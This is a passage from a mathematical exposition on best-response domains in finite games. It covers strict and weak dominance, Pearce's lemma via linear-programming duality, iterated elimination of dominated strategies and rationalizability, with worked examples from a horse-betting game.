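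An estimate of a domain's size would be enough to decide whether listing it is feasible. For up-sets, *Approximating the partition function of the ferromagnetic Potts model* (2010) includes this estimation problem in a class of problems that are all as hard as estimating the number of independent sets in a bipartite graph. According to *Approximate counting of vertices of 0/1 polytopes* (Guo and Jerrum, 2026), no efficient method is known for these problems, and there is no evidence that they are among the hardest estimation problems.

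For domains in general, even roughly estimating the number of supports in D(x) is NP-hard. In the game from the hitting set proof with k = n, every hitting set has at most k columns, so D(x) consists of all the hitting sets. Let the columns be the vertices of a graph with at least one edge, and let the sets Cᵢ be the edges, with two columns each. A set of vertices is then a hitting set exactly when the remaining vertices form an independent set, so D(x) has as many supports as the graph has independent sets.

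Finding the size α of the largest independent set in a graph with v vertices is NP-hard. We replace each vertex with r = v + 3 copies, and join two copies whenever their original vertices are joined. An independent set in the new graph consists of at least one copy of each member of an independent set I in the old graph, so each I gives (2ʳ − 1)^|I| independent sets. The old graph has at most 2ᵛ independent sets, so the new graph has between (2ʳ − 1)^α and 2ᵛ(2ʳ − 1)^α. Because 2ʳ − 1 is greater than 4·2ᵛ, estimating the number of independent sets in the new graph within a factor of two is enough to determine α.

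The number of corners is also hard to estimate. Guo and Jerrum prove that no efficient randomized algorithm can estimate it to any desired accuracy, even for polytopes whose corners have only 0/1 coordinates, unless every NP problem has an efficient randomized algorithm. One can turn any polytope into a best-response region with the same number of corners, so we cannot expect to predict in general how many corners lrs will list.

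### How large domains are in practice

Aras and colleagues use a graph in which a set of rows links to each set of columns that is in all of those rows' domains, and sets of columns link to sets of rows in the same way. For 10 × 10 test games generated by the program GAMUT, they report a few measurements of the share of possible links that exist, which is the share of ones in the graph's adjacency matrix.

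| Type of game | Share of possible links |
|---|---|
| Random payoffs | about 65% |
| War of Attrition (players choose how long to hold out for a prize) | 15% |
| Guess Two Thirds (players try to name two thirds of the average guess) | 15% |
| Location Game (sellers choose where to set up shop) | 10% |

These percentages appear to count links from sets of rows, not the average share of supports in a single row's domain. If a set of columns is in the domains of r of the ten rows, it has links from 2ʳ − 1 of the 1,023 nonempty sets of rows, which is only about half of them when r = 9. An average of 65% would therefore require at least 30% of the column sets to be in the domains of all ten rows. That seems high for random payoffs, so the figure may refer to single rows instead. Aras and colleagues leave out the details for lack of space.

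On either reading, the average domain in the random games contains at least 65% of the possible supports (about 665 of 1,023), because r/10 is never smaller than (2ʳ − 1)/1,023. The low percentages for the other three types of game do not prove that individual domains are small. If every support were in the domains of exactly seven rows, only 12% of the links would exist, but the average domain would contain 70% of the supports.

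For a domain of 665 supports, the tree search that reuses beliefs needs roughly 665 to 1,023 programs, at most about a third fewer than brute force. If the domain contained only 102 supports, a tenth of the total, the search would need at most 434 programs, because the number of live choices with d decided columns cannot exceed 2ᵈ or 102.

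## How dominance explains empty domains and missing supports

One belief is enough to show that a support belongs to a row's domain. To show that a support is missing, we have to rule out infinitely many beliefs. So far we have relied on a linear program that finds no suitable belief, but a single mixed strategy of player 1 is also enough. If a mixture gives a higher expected payoff than row x in every column, the domain of x is empty. If it gives at least as high a payoff as x on every column of S and a higher one on at least one of them, S is missing from the domain. Conversely, there is such a mixture for every empty domain and every missing support.

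### Empty domains

In a finite two-player game, D(x) is empty exactly when some pure or mixed strategy strictly dominates x.

Aras and colleagues write that strictly dominated strategies have empty domains. This is true by definition in their paper, because they call a strategy strictly dominated if it is not a best response to any belief. The usual definition compares payoffs column by column and does not involve beliefs, so under that definition the statement needs a proof.

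If a mixture p gives a higher payoff than x in every column, then p has a higher expected payoff than x against any belief. For each belief, at least one of the rows in p therefore also has a higher expected payoff than x, so x is never a best response.

For the other direction, we use LP1, the program that finds the largest lead x can have over its closest rival. It maximises ε subject to

- Aₓ′·q + ε ≤ Aₓ·q for every row x′ other than x,
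- q₁ + … + qₙ = 1 and qⱼ ≥ 0 for every column j.

If the game has at least two rows, LP1 always has an optimum, because every belief is feasible when ε is low enough and ε cannot exceed the largest difference between two payoffs. Row x is a best response to some belief exactly when the optimum is at least zero.

To find the dual, we multiply the constraint for each rival x′ by a number p(x′) ≥ 0, the equation by a number w of either sign, and each constraint −qⱼ ≤ 0 by a number sⱼ ≥ 0. The left sides must add up to the objective, ε. Each rival's constraint contains ε once, so the numbers p(x′) must sum to 1. They therefore form a mixed strategy over the other rows. Let gⱼ be the amount by which this mixture's payoff in column j exceeds that of x. Since qⱼ must cancel out,

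gⱼ + w − sⱼ = 0 for every column j.

The right sides add up to w, which is the bound on ε. Because sⱼ is not negative, w must be at least −gⱼ for every j, and the lowest possible w is minus the smallest gain. Call the smallest gain of a mixture its margin. The dual looks for the mixture with the largest margin, and by the duality theorem,

optimum of LP1 = −(largest margin of any mixture of the other rows).

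If D(x) is empty, the optimum is negative. Some mixture then has a positive margin, so it strictly dominates x.

For Broker A, LP1 has an optimum of −0.1. Broker A's lead is q₁ − 0.6 over Pass and 0.4 − q₁ over Bet 1. These leads add up to −0.2, so the smaller one is at most −0.1. At the belief (0.5, 0.25, 0.25) both are −0.1, and the leads over the other three rows are higher. The bound comes from adding the leads over Pass and Bet 1 with equal weight, so the dual solution is an even mixture of those two rows.

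| Strategy | Horse 1 wins | Horse 2 wins | Horse 3 wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half Bet 1, half Pass | 0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| Broker A | 0.4 | −0.6 | −0.6 |
| Gain | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

No single row strictly dominates Broker A. Bet 1 pays less than Broker A if horse 1 loses, and Pass, Bet 2 and Bet 3 pay less if horse 1 wins. Broker B pays 0.1 more than Broker A if horse 1 or horse 2 wins, but 0.1 less if horse 3 wins. Comparing the rows in pairs therefore doesn't show that Broker A's domain is empty.

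### Pearce's lemma and its proofs

Game theorists usually credit this theorem to Pearce (1984), in *Rationalizable Strategic Behavior and the Problem of Perfection*. The study of undominated choices is older. Curello, Sinander and Whitmeyer (2025), in *The comparative statics of dominance*, trace it to Pareto (1906) in social choice, Borel (1921) in game theory and Wald (1939) in statistics. Much of this literature concerns when every undominated choice is optimal under some probability distribution. Gale and Sherman's work on finite two-person games appeared in the 1950 volume *Contributions to the Theory of Games* (reviewed by Wolfowitz in *Book Review*, 1951).

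Pearce derived the lemma from the existence of Nash equilibria. Suppose that x is never a best response, and consider a new game in which player 1 receives the gain over x and player 2 receives minus that gain. This game has a Nash equilibrium (σ, τ) in mixed strategies. Since x is not a best response to τ, some row has a positive gain against τ, and so does σ, because it is a best response to τ. Player 2's best response τ minimizes the gain against σ, so no column gives σ a smaller gain than τ does. Therefore σ has a positive gain in every column and strictly dominates x. Zoble (2025), in *Hierarchies of Beliefs and Measurable Uniformizations*, adapts this argument to some infinite games.

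Apt presents a geometric proof from Fudenberg and Tirole's 1991 textbook, which starts from a row x that no mixture strictly dominates. Each mixture becomes a point with n coordinates, its gains over x in the n columns. These points form a convex set, and none of them has all its coordinates positive. A hyperplane through the origin therefore separates this set from the points whose coordinates are all positive, so there are numbers c₁, …, cₙ, not all zero, such that c·g ≤ 0 for the gains g of every mixture and c·y ≥ 0 for every point y with all coordinates positive. No cⱼ can be negative, because a point y with a very large jth coordinate would then make c·y negative. Dividing the numbers by their sum gives a belief against which no mixture gains anything over x, so x is a best response to it.

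This proof constructs a belief for an undominated row. In *Dominance and Optimality*, Cheng and Börgers (2023) instead follow Fishburn's 1975 approach, which constructs a mixture for a row that is never a best response. For each belief, they list the rivals' leads over x, and they use a plane to separate the set of these lists from the lists with no positive entry. The plane's coefficients are the weights of a dominating mixture. LP1 covers both cases, because its solution contains a belief and its dual solution contains a mixture.

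### Finding a dominating mixture

Conitzer and Sandholm use a linear program to look for the mixture. They first add a constant to all payoffs to make them positive, which does not affect dominance. The program then minimises the total weight on player 1's rows while requiring the weighted payoffs in each column to sum to at least x's payoff there. Row x is strictly dominated exactly when the minimum is below 1. Assigning the unused weight to any row then raises the payoff in every column above that of x, because all payoffs are positive.

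If we add 2 to every payoff in the betting game, the payoffs are (2.4, 1.4, 1.4) for Broker A, (3, 1, 1) for Bet 1 and (2, 2, 2) for Pass. The smallest total weight that gives at least Broker A's payoffs is 0.95, with 0.5 on Bet 1 and 0.45 on Pass, and these weights match Broker A's payoffs exactly. Adding the remaining 0.05 to Pass gives the even mixture from the dual of LP1. Adding it to Bet 1 gives another dominating mixture, with gains of 0.15, 0.05 and 0.05.

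If we add k instead of 2, the minimum is 1 − 0.1/k, so a constant of 1,000 gives 0.9999. With a large constant, rounding can make it hard to tell whether the minimum is below 1. LP1 avoids this problem because adding a constant to every payoff does not change its optimum.

A strictly dominated row always has a dominating mixture of at most n rows, however many rows the game has. To see this, suppose an optimal solution of Conitzer and Sandholm's program gives positive weight to more than n rows. Keeping the total payoff in each column unchanged imposes n equations on more than n weights, so some nonzero change to the weights satisfies them all. We apply this change or its reverse, whichever does not increase the total weight, until one of the weights reaches zero. Repeating this leaves at most n rows, and we can give the unused weight to one of them. In a game with two columns, we therefore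 only need to consider mixtures of at most two rows.

Conitzer and Sandholm give three reasons to look for a dominating mixture of few rows. It takes less space to write down, and it makes clear which rows matter. Its dominance can also depend less on the player's attitude to risk, since a single dominating row is better for anyone who prefers higher payoffs. But deciding whether any mixture of at most k rows dominates x is NP-complete.

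The proof uses set cover, the problem of deciding whether k sets from a given list together contain every element. Each element becomes a column and each set becomes a row, which pays k + 1 in the columns of its elements and 0 elsewhere. Row x pays 1 in every column. If k sets cover all the elements, playing each with probability 1/k pays at least (k + 1)/k in every column, which is more than 1. Conversely, a mixture that dominates x must pay a positive amount in every column, so its sets cover all the elements. For a small fixed k, trying every choice of k rows takes on the order of mᵏ linear programs.

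### Missing supports

A row x with a nonempty domain D(x) can still lack some supports. A support S is missing from D(x) exactly when some mixture weakly dominates x *on S*, meaning that the mixture pays at least as much as x in every column of S and more in at least one of them.

Suppose first that a mixture weakly dominates x on S, and let q be any belief with support S. The mixture's gain over x against q is the average of its gains on S, weighted by positive probabilities. None of these gains is negative and at least one is positive, so the average is positive. Some row in the mixture therefore does better than x against q, so S is not in D(x).

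For the converse, recall the version of the support test in which the weights z need not sum to 1. If S is missing, no weights on the columns of S satisfy

- (Aₓ′ − Aₓ)·z ≤ 0 for every row x′ other than x,
- −zⱼ ≤ −1 for every column j in S.

Some combination of these constraints, with multipliers u(x′) ≥ 0 and sⱼ ≥ 0, must then give a contradiction. On the left, every zⱼ must cancel, so the rivals' gains over x in column j, weighted by u, add up to sⱼ. The right side equals minus the sum of the sⱼ and must be negative for a contradiction, so at least one sⱼ is positive. The u(x′) therefore cannot all be zero, and dividing them by their sum gives a mixture that does at least as well as x in every column of S and better in at least one.

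Broker B has only {1, 2} in its domain, so six supports are missing. The table gives a mixture that excludes each of them.

| Missing support | Mixture | Its payoffs on the support | Broker B's payoffs |
|---|---|---|---|
| {1} | Bet 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| {2} | Bet 2 | 1 | −0.5 |
| {3} | Bet 3 | 1 | −0.7 |
| {1, 3} | 0.6 Bet 1, 0.4 Pass | 0.6, −0.6 | 0.5, −0.7 |
| {2, 3} | Pass | 0, 0 | −0.5, −0.7 |
| {1, 2, 3} | 0.5 Bet 1, 0.5 Pass | 0.5, −0.5, −0.5 | 0.5, −0.5, −0.7 |

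In the first five rows of the table, the mixture has a higher payoff in every column of the support. In the last row, its payoff equals Broker B's if horse 1 or 2 wins and is 0.2 higher if horse 3 wins. These two cases correspond to the two negative results of LP2. Applied to the game with only the columns of S, the theorem on empty domains shows that LP2(S, N∖S) is infeasible exactly when some mixture strictly dominates x on S. If some mixture weakly dominates x on S but none strictly dominates it, the optimum is zero.

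Such a mixture proves that a support is missing from the domain, just as a belief proves that a support is in it. Anyone can check the mixture in exact fractions, without relying on a solver's rounded result.

A single mixture can exclude every support that is not contained in the relevancy set R(x). For each column k outside R(x), no weights zⱼ ≥ 0 satisfy both the comparisons with the rivals and zₖ ≥ 1, so the same argument gives a mixture that never pays less than x and pays more in column k. The average of these mixtures never pays less than x and pays more in every column outside R(x). If R(x) is not empty, the average pays the same as x in every column of R(x), because x is a best response to a belief with that support. For Broker B, the average is again the even mixture of Bet 1 and Pass. It excludes the four supports that contain horse 3, so the only missing supports left to explain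 are {1} and {2}.

### Weak dominance in the whole game

If S contains all the columns, then by the theorem x is weakly dominated exactly when N is not in D(x). Apt states this as the second part of Pearce's lemma, that a pure strategy is weakly dominated by a mixed strategy exactly when it is not a best response to any mixed strategy that uses every column.

A weakly dominated row can still be a best response to other beliefs. *Monotone Equilibrium, Admissibility and Perfection* (He, Sun and Xu, 2026) gives an example of a first-price auction, where the higher bidder wins and pays their own bid. Bids are whole numbers from 0 to 8, and the bidders split ties evenly. Bidder 1 values the item at between 0 and 5, and bidder 2 at between 7 and 8. In one equilibrium, bidder 1 always bids 5 and bidder 2 always bids 6.

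Suppose that bidder 1's value is 4. A bid of 5 gives bidder 1 a payoff of 0 if the other bid is 6, 7 or 8, −0.5 in a tie at 5, and −1 if the other bid is lower. A bid of 0 never loses money, and it has an expected payoff of 2 if the other bid is 0. It therefore weakly dominates the bid of 5, which is a best response only if bidder 1 is sure to lose the auction. The domain of 5 consists of the seven nonempty subsets of {6, 7, 8}.

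Some equilibrium concepts exclude weakly dominated strategies by requiring each player's strategy to remain a best response when opponents might make any mistake with a small probability. In *Correlated Perfect Equilibrium*, Kline, Huang and Man (2026) apply this idea to games where a mediator recommends a strategy to each player. They add small errors to the recommendations, so that several players' mistakes can be correlated, and show that this excludes every weakly dominated strategy.

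LP1 also shows whether N is in the domain, unless the optimum is zero. Cheng and Börgers call a strategy redundant if a mixture of the other strategies gives exactly the same payoff whatever the opponent plays. They prove that a strategy is the only best response to some opponent strategy, pure or mixed, exactly when it is neither weakly dominated nor redundant. For a row x, this means that the optimum of LP1 is positive.

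| Optimum of LP1 | Best that a mixture of the other rows can do | Domain of x |
|---|---|---|
| negative | pays more than x in every column | empty |
| zero | never pays less, and pays more in some column | not empty, but lacks N |
| zero | can only tie with x in every column | contains N |
| positive | pays less than x in some column | contains N |

Broker B is in the second row of this table. A broker who offered the half-unit stake on horse 1 without a fee would be in the third row. This offer would pay (0.5, −0.5, −0.5), the same as an even mixture of Bet 1 and Pass. It would be a best response whenever q₁ = 1/2, so its domain would consist of {1, 2}, {1, 3} and {1, 2, 3}.

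If all payoffs are 0 or 1, we can find missing supports without linear programs. Conitzer and Sandholm prove that in such games, any pure strategy weakly dominated by a mixture is also weakly dominated by a pure strategy. Wherever x gives 1, every row in the mixture must also give 1. The mixture does better than x in some column, so x gives 0 there and at least one of these rows gives 1. That row alone weakly dominates x. The same argument applies when we restrict the game to the columns of S, so S is missing from D(x) exactly when a single row weakly dominates x on S. For example, if x gives (1, 0, 0) and the only other row gives (1, 1, 0), the other row weakly dominates x on every support that contains column 2 and on no others. The domain of x is therefore {1}, {3} and {1, 3}.

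Weak dominance also explains which supports are missing from joint domains. A mixture is a best response exactly when every row in its support is, so S belongs to the joint domain of several rows exactly when their equal mixture is a best response to some belief with support S. If we treat this mixture as a row, the theorem implies that S is missing from the joint domain exactly when some mixture weakly dominates the equal mixture on S. For example, the equal mixture of Bet 1 and Bet 2 pays (0, 0, −1). Pass weakly dominates it on every support that contains horse 3, so no such support is in the joint domain.

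### Several opponents and infinitely many strategies

With three or more players, the columns become combinations of the opponents' strategies. Strict dominance works as before, and Conitzer and Sandholm treat all the opponents as one player when they test for it. Whether a strategy is a best response to some belief, however, depends on which beliefs we allow. A correlated belief can assign any probabilities to the combinations, but if the opponents choose independently, the probability of a combination is the product of the probabilities of the separate choices. *The Many Faces of Rationalizability* notes that Pearce's result is about two players and that Osborne and Rubinstein's 1994 version for any number of players uses correlated mixed strategies.

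Suppose that players 2 and 3 each choose left (L) or right (R), and player 1 has four rows:

| Row | L, L | L, R | R, L | R, R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| y | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| z | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Safe | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 |

If (L, L) and (R, R) each have probability 1/2, then x, y and z all yield 1 and x is a best response, so no mixture strictly dominates it. Now suppose the opponents choose independently and play L with probabilities a and b. Row x does at least as well as y and z only if (L, L) and (R, R) are equally likely, so ab = (1 − a)(1 − b), or a + b = 1. Then x yields 2a(1 − a), which is at most 0.5, while the safe row yields 0.75. With independent beliefs, x therefore has an empty domain, although no strategy strictly dominates it.

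The proofs fail here because the set of independent beliefs is not convex. For example, being sure of (L, L) and being sure of (R, R) are both independent beliefs, but their average is not. Cheng and Börgers assume convexity in their general theorem so that this step works.

The theorem also extends to some infinite games. *Equivalence between best responses and undominated* covers games with compact strategy sets, such as the interval from 0 to 1. Zoble's version requires compact sets and continuous payoffs, and Zoble notes that the equivalence does not hold for infinite games in general.

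In one game, player 2 names a positive whole number, and player 1 either names one or stays out. Staying out gives player 1 a payoff of 0. Naming k gives 1 if player 2's number is at most k and −1 otherwise. Whatever player 1 believes, some k is large enough that player 2's number is at most k with probability above 1/2. Naming that k has a positive expected payoff, so staying out is never a best response. Yet no mixture strictly dominates staying out, because any mixture names very large numbers only with small probability, so its expected payoff is negative when player 2's number is large enough.

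The result still holds with infinitely many rows if the number of columns is finite, because Apt's geometric proof never uses the number of rows. Having infinitely many rows can even make mixtures unnecessary. If the bettor could stake any amount between 0 and 1 on horse 1, staking half a unit would be a pure strategy that strictly dominates Broker A. *Pure strategy dominance with quasiconcave utility functions* proves more generally that, under certain conditions, an action is never a best response exactly when a single other action dominates it. Payoffs must be continuous and quasiconcave in a player's own action, meaning that an action between two others is never worse than both. The action sets must be compact, convex and metrizable (their topology comes from a distance).

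### How often a domain is empty

Suppose that a bettor can pass, for a payoff of zero, or choose one of m − 1 bets on n horses, and that each bet's payoff for each horse is drawn independently from a continuous distribution that is symmetric around zero. Passing has an empty domain if some mixture of the bets makes a profit whichever horse wins. This happens with the same probability as getting at most m − 2 heads in n + m − 2 tosses of a fair coin.

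To prove this, give each bet a weight, which may be positive or negative. We keep track of the signs of n + m − 1 numbers, namely the m − 1 weights and the n total payoffs, one for each horse. Each number is zero on a plane through the origin in the (m − 1)-dimensional space of weights, and these planes cut the space into regions. Passing has an empty domain exactly when all n + m − 1 numbers are positive in one of the regions. (If a dominating mixture leaves out some bets, we can give them tiny positive weights without losing the profit.)

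There are 2ⁿ⁺ᵐ⁻¹ sign patterns. Reversing the signs of all payoffs in a row or column turns one pattern into another without changing the probabilities of the game. Every pattern is therefore equally likely to have a region, so the probability that the all-positive pattern has one is the number of regions divided by the number of patterns.

Let r(k, d) be the number of regions that k planes form in d dimensions. With continuous payoffs, the planes are in general position with probability 1. If we add the kth plane, the earlier ones cut it into r(k − 1, d − 1) pieces, each of which splits one region in two. Hence

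r(k, d) = r(k − 1, d) + r(k − 1, d − 1).

Dividing by 2ᵏ gives the share of patterns that have a region, and this share is the average of the shares for (k − 1, d) and (k − 1, d − 1). The chance of at most d − 1 heads in k − 1 tosses follows the same rule, because the last toss is equally likely to be heads or tails. The starting values also agree. With one plane, the share is 1. In one dimension there are always two regions, so the share is 2/2ᵏ, which is the chance of no heads in k − 1 tosses. Setting k = n + m − 1 and d = m − 1 gives the result.

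| Rows (including the row of zeros) | Columns | Probability of an empty domain |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10 | 0.001 |
| 5 | 10 | 0.046 |
| 10 | 10 | 0.407 |
| 20 | 10 | 0.956 |

In games with ten rows and ten columns, passing has an empty domain about 41% of the time, but a single bet strictly dominates it only about 0.9% of the time. So in almost all the games where the domain is empty, only a mixture strictly dominates passing.

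Exact ties have probability zero, so a support is missing from the domain exactly when some mixture strictly dominates the row of zeros on the support's columns. The formula therefore also gives the probability that a support with s columns is in the domain. It equals the probability of getting at least m − 1 heads in s + m − 2 fair coin tosses. With ten rows and ten columns, this is 1/512 for a single column, 13% for five columns and 59% for all ten. Adding the probabilities for all 1,023 supports gives an average domain of about 158 supports, or 15%.

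Aras and colleagues' measurements for random 10 × 10 games imply an average of at least 65%. Part of the difference may be that they assume the players have already removed strictly dominated strategies. The row of zeros is also easier to dominate than a row of random payoffs, which may include high entries that are hard to beat. For example, with one column and two random rivals, a row of zeros has an empty domain with probability 3/4. A random row in its place has one with probability 2/3, because it is the best of the three a third of the time.

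## Repeated removal of strategies with empty domains

A player who maximizes expected payoff never chooses a row with an empty domain, whatever they believe about the opponent. If player 2 understands this, player 2 can ignore such rows, and some columns may then no longer be a best response to any remaining belief. Player 1 can ignore those columns in turn, and so on. Game theorists call this process *iterated elimination of strictly dominated strategies* because, in a finite two-player game, the strategies with empty domains are exactly the strictly dominated ones.

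One list of the domains, made at the start, is enough for the whole process, so they do not have to be worked out again for the smaller game that each removal leaves.

### How a removal changes the other domains

Removing rows with empty domains changes no other row's domain. Each remaining row is compared with fewer rows, so its domain cannot shrink. It cannot grow either. Suppose a remaining row x is a best response to a belief q in the smaller game. In the original game, some row y is a best response to q. The domain of y is not empty, so y is still in the smaller game, and x does at least as well as y against q. So x is a best response to q in the original game too.

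In the betting game, we can remove Broker A without changing the domains of the other five rows. Removing Pass, whose domain is not empty, adds {1, 2, 3} to the domain of Broker B. Without Pass, Broker B is a best response to the belief that gives each horse a probability of 1/3, because it loses about 0.23 on average, while Broker A loses 0.27 and each of the three bets loses 0.33.

Removing a column deletes the supports that contain it from every row's domain and changes nothing else. A belief that gives this column probability zero is a belief in both games, and each row has the same expected payoff against it in both. Suppose that horse 3 withdraws from the race, followed by horse 2:

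| Row | Domain | After horse 3 withdraws | After horse 2 withdraws too |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bet 1 | {1}, {1, 2}, {1, 3}, {1, 2, 3} | {1}, {1, 2} | {1} |
| Bet 2 | {2}, {1, 2}, {2, 3}, {1, 2, 3} | {2}, {1, 2} | empty |
| Bet 3 | {3}, {1, 3}, {2, 3}, {1, 2, 3} | empty | empty |
| Pass | {1, 2}, {1, 3}, {2, 3}, {1, 2, 3} | {1, 2} | empty |
| Broker B | {1, 2} | {1, 2} | empty |

At each stage, a row's current domain therefore consists of the supports in its original domain that contain no removed column. The row is removed once every support in its original domain contains a removed column. Only the supports that contain no smaller member of the domain need checking, because whenever a larger support survives, so does the smaller one inside it. For Pass, these are the three pairs of horses, so Pass is removed once two horses have withdrawn. The same rule applies to columns, whose domains consist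 of sets of rows.

Conitzer and Sandholm give a small game in which removing a column leads to the removal of a row. Each cell lists player 1's payoff, then player 2's.

| | L | R |
|---|---|---|
| Up | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
| Down | 0, 1 | 1, 0 |

Column L always gives player 2 a higher payoff than R, so the domain of R is empty. The domain of Up consists of {L} and {L, R}, and the domain of Down consists of {R} and {L, R}. Both supports in Down's domain contain R, so removing R empties that domain and Down is removed too. Up's domain still contains {L}, so only Up and L remain. Player 1 needs to consider player 2's payoffs to rule out Down, because Down is a best response whenever R has a probability of at least 1/2.

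### Why the order does not matter

We can remove strategies with empty domains in any order, including a column before we have dealt with all the rows, and the final result is the same. Suppose that two analysts reduce the same game in different orders, each until no empty domain is left. If the first analyst removed any strategy that the second kept, let s be the earliest one removed. When the first analyst removed s, every support in its original domain contained a strategy that the first analyst had already removed. The second analyst also removed all of those strategies, because s was the earliest exception, so s has an empty domain in the second analyst's final game. This contradicts the assumption that the second analyst had finished. The first analyst therefore removed nothing that the second kept, and by the same argument the second removed nothing that the first kept.

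Neither player can run out of strategies, because some row is always a best response to any belief about the remaining columns.

Apt's *Uniform Proofs of Order Independence for Various Strategy Elimination Procedures* derives this result and several related ones from Newman's lemma, a general result about step-by-step reductions. If no sequence of steps goes on forever, and any two alternative first steps can lead back to a common point, then all sequences from the same start end at the same place. Apt calls a form of dominance *hereditary* if it carries over from a game to its smaller versions. For strict dominance, this means that an empty domain stays empty, and the argument about the two analysts relies on this fact.

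The games have to be finite. Suppose that a player names any number strictly between 0 and 1 and receives it as a payoff. Every number is strictly dominated by any higher one, so if we may remove any set of dominated numbers in one step, we can end with only 0.5 or only 0.9. The proof that domains do not grow fails here because it assumes that every belief has a best response.

### Rationalizability

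Bernheim and Pearce introduced *rationalizable* strategies in separate papers in the same 1984 issue of *Econometrica*. In *Rationalizable Strategic Behavior*, Bernheim argued that rationality alone does not require a player to choose a Nash equilibrium strategy. Pearce asked what one can infer about the outcome of a game from the players' rationality and information. A strategy is rationalizable if it is a best response to a belief about the opponent's strategies, where every strategy given positive probability is itself a best response to some belief about the player's own strategies, and so on without end.

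Domains let us replace this endless chain with a finite condition. A set of rows X and a set of columns Y are *self-supporting* if each row in X has a support in its domain that lies inside Y, and each column in Y has a support in its domain that lies inside X. A strategy is rationalizable if it belongs to either set in such a pair.

The strategies that survive the elimination are exactly the rationalizable ones. The survivors are self-supporting because none of them has an empty domain. Conversely, the elimination never removes a member of a self-supporting pair. For the first member to be removed, every support in its domain would have to contain an already removed strategy, but one of those supports lies inside the pair, which is still intact. *Pure strategy dominance with quasiconcave utility functions* credits this equivalence for finite games to Pearce.

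The two supports of a Nash equilibrium are self-supporting, so elimination never removes a strategy that an equilibrium uses. Elimination doesn't create new equilibria either, because a row that is a best response to a belief about the surviving columns in the reduced game is also a best response to that belief in the original game. Analysts therefore often shrink a game this way before computing an equilibrium, as *Dominated Actions in Imperfect-Information Games* (2025) describes.

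Rationalizable choices need not form an equilibrium. In von Stengel's game with three rows and two columns, all five strategies have nonempty domains, so none is removed. Player 1 may choose row 3 in the belief that player 2 will choose column 2. Player 2 may choose column 2 in the belief that player 1 will choose row 2, against which column 2 gives player 2 a payoff of 4 and column 1 gives 2. Against row 3, however, column 2 gives player 2 a payoff of 0, and column 1 would have given 3. Each player chose a best response to their belief, but player 2's belief was wrong. In a Nash equilibrium, both players' beliefs about each other's choices are correct.

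With more than two players, elimination keeps the actions that are best responses to some correlated belief about the other players' surviving actions. *Who Observes Whom* (2026) states this in a study of players who observe only some of their opponents. If players must believe that their opponents choose independently, fewer actions may be rationalizable.

### Weak dominance

A row is weakly dominated exactly when its domain does not contain the set of all columns. We can remove such rows repeatedly too, and the original list of domains is again enough to do this. If a mixture weakly dominates a row, we can leave that row out of the mixture and rescale the other weights. Against any belief, some other row does at least as well as the removed one, so the removal changes neither the highest available payoff nor the other rows' domains.

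Let Y be the set of remaining columns. A row passes the test for strict dominance if its original domain contains some support inside Y, so removing columns can make a passing row fail but never a failing row pass. A row passes the test for weak dominance if the domain contains Y itself. Because a domain can contain a set without containing its subsets or supersets, removing columns can change this result in either direction, so the order of removal can matter.

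Conitzer and Sandholm's example has two rows and three columns:

| | L | M | R |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up | 1, 1 | 0, 0 | 1, 0 |
| Down | 1, 1 | 1, 0 | 0, 0 |

Player 2 always gets 1 from L and 0 from M or R, so we can remove M and R at any time. Up is a best response when R is at least as likely as M, and Down when M is at least as likely as R. The domain of Up therefore contains every support except {M} and {L, M}, and the domain of Down contains every support except {R} and {L, R}.

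| Remaining columns | In the domain of Up? | In the domain of Down? | Row we can remove |
|---|---|---|---|
| {L, M, R} | yes | yes | neither |
| {L, R} | yes | no | Down |
| {L, M} | no | yes | Up |
| {L} | yes | yes | neither |

If we remove M and then test the rows, we remove Down. If we remove R and then test the rows, we remove Up. If we remove both M and R before testing the rows, we keep both rows.

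In this game, the differences don't matter because every outcome gives each player 1. If player 2 instead got 2 when the players choose Up and L, the same removals would still be possible, and their order would decide whether player 2 ends up with 2 or 1. Apt describes a condition that rules this out, called *nice* weak dominance. Wherever the dominating and the dominated strategy give their own player the same payoff, they must also give every other player the same payoff. Every order of removal then leads to the same game, up to renaming strategies and removing duplicates. Zero-sum games always meet this condition, since a tie for one player is a tie for the other. *On the order of eliminating dominated strategies* (1990) also includes zero-sum games among the cases where the reduced game is unique, in a slightly weaker sense than for strict dominance.

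Without such a condition, it's hard to determine what weak dominance can remove. Conitzer and Sandholm prove that deciding whether *some* order removes a given strategy is NP-complete, even if every payoff is 0 or 1. The same is true of deciding whether some order leaves each player with one strategy. *The complexity of eliminating dominated strategies* (1993) had already found that questions about strict dominance are easy, while some questions about weaker forms are NP-complete.

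Conitzer and Sandholm's proof uses the switch from the 2 × 3 game to encode a logical formula. Each variable has its own removable column, and all the variables share one more. Removing the variable's own column first makes it possible to remove a row that stands for "true", while removing the shared column first makes it possible to remove a row that stands for "false" instead. Once both columns are gone, the two rows tie and neither can be removed any more. The order of removal thus assigns a truth value to each variable. Each clause of the formula is a list of conditions, at least one of which must hold, and its column can be removed only after the row for one of those conditions. The target row can be removed only after all the clause columns, and some order removes them all exactly when the formula has a solution.

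### The cost of elimination

Iterated strict dominance takes polynomial time, because the order of removal doesn't matter and one linear program tests one strategy. We can avoid most repeated tests by keeping the belief that the program returns for each row. This belief proves that the row has a nonempty domain until a column in its support is removed, and the row needs a new program only then. Since at most n − 1 columns can be removed, each row needs at most n programs. Each column likewise needs at most m, so 2mn programs are enough. A 10 × 10 game needs at most 200 programs, while listing all twenty domains by brute force takes 20,460. Listing the domains first is worthwhile only if they are also needed for something else, such as finding equilibria.

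If only pure strategies may dominate, no linear programs are needed. The obvious method compares every pair of rows and every pair of columns after each removal, which takes on the order of (m + n)⁴ steps. *A Note on Strategy Elimination in Bimatrix Games* (Knuth, Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis, 1988) reduces this to (m + n)³. For each ordered pair of rows, its method counts the columns that prevent the first row from dominating the second, and it does the same for pairs of columns. When a count reaches zero, the second strategy in the pair can be removed. In the betting game, for example, horse 3 is the only column that prevents Broker B from dominating Broker A. If horse 3 withdraws, the count falls from 1 to 0, so Broker A can be removed. Updating the counts after each removal takes about (m + n)² steps, and there are fewer than m + n removals.

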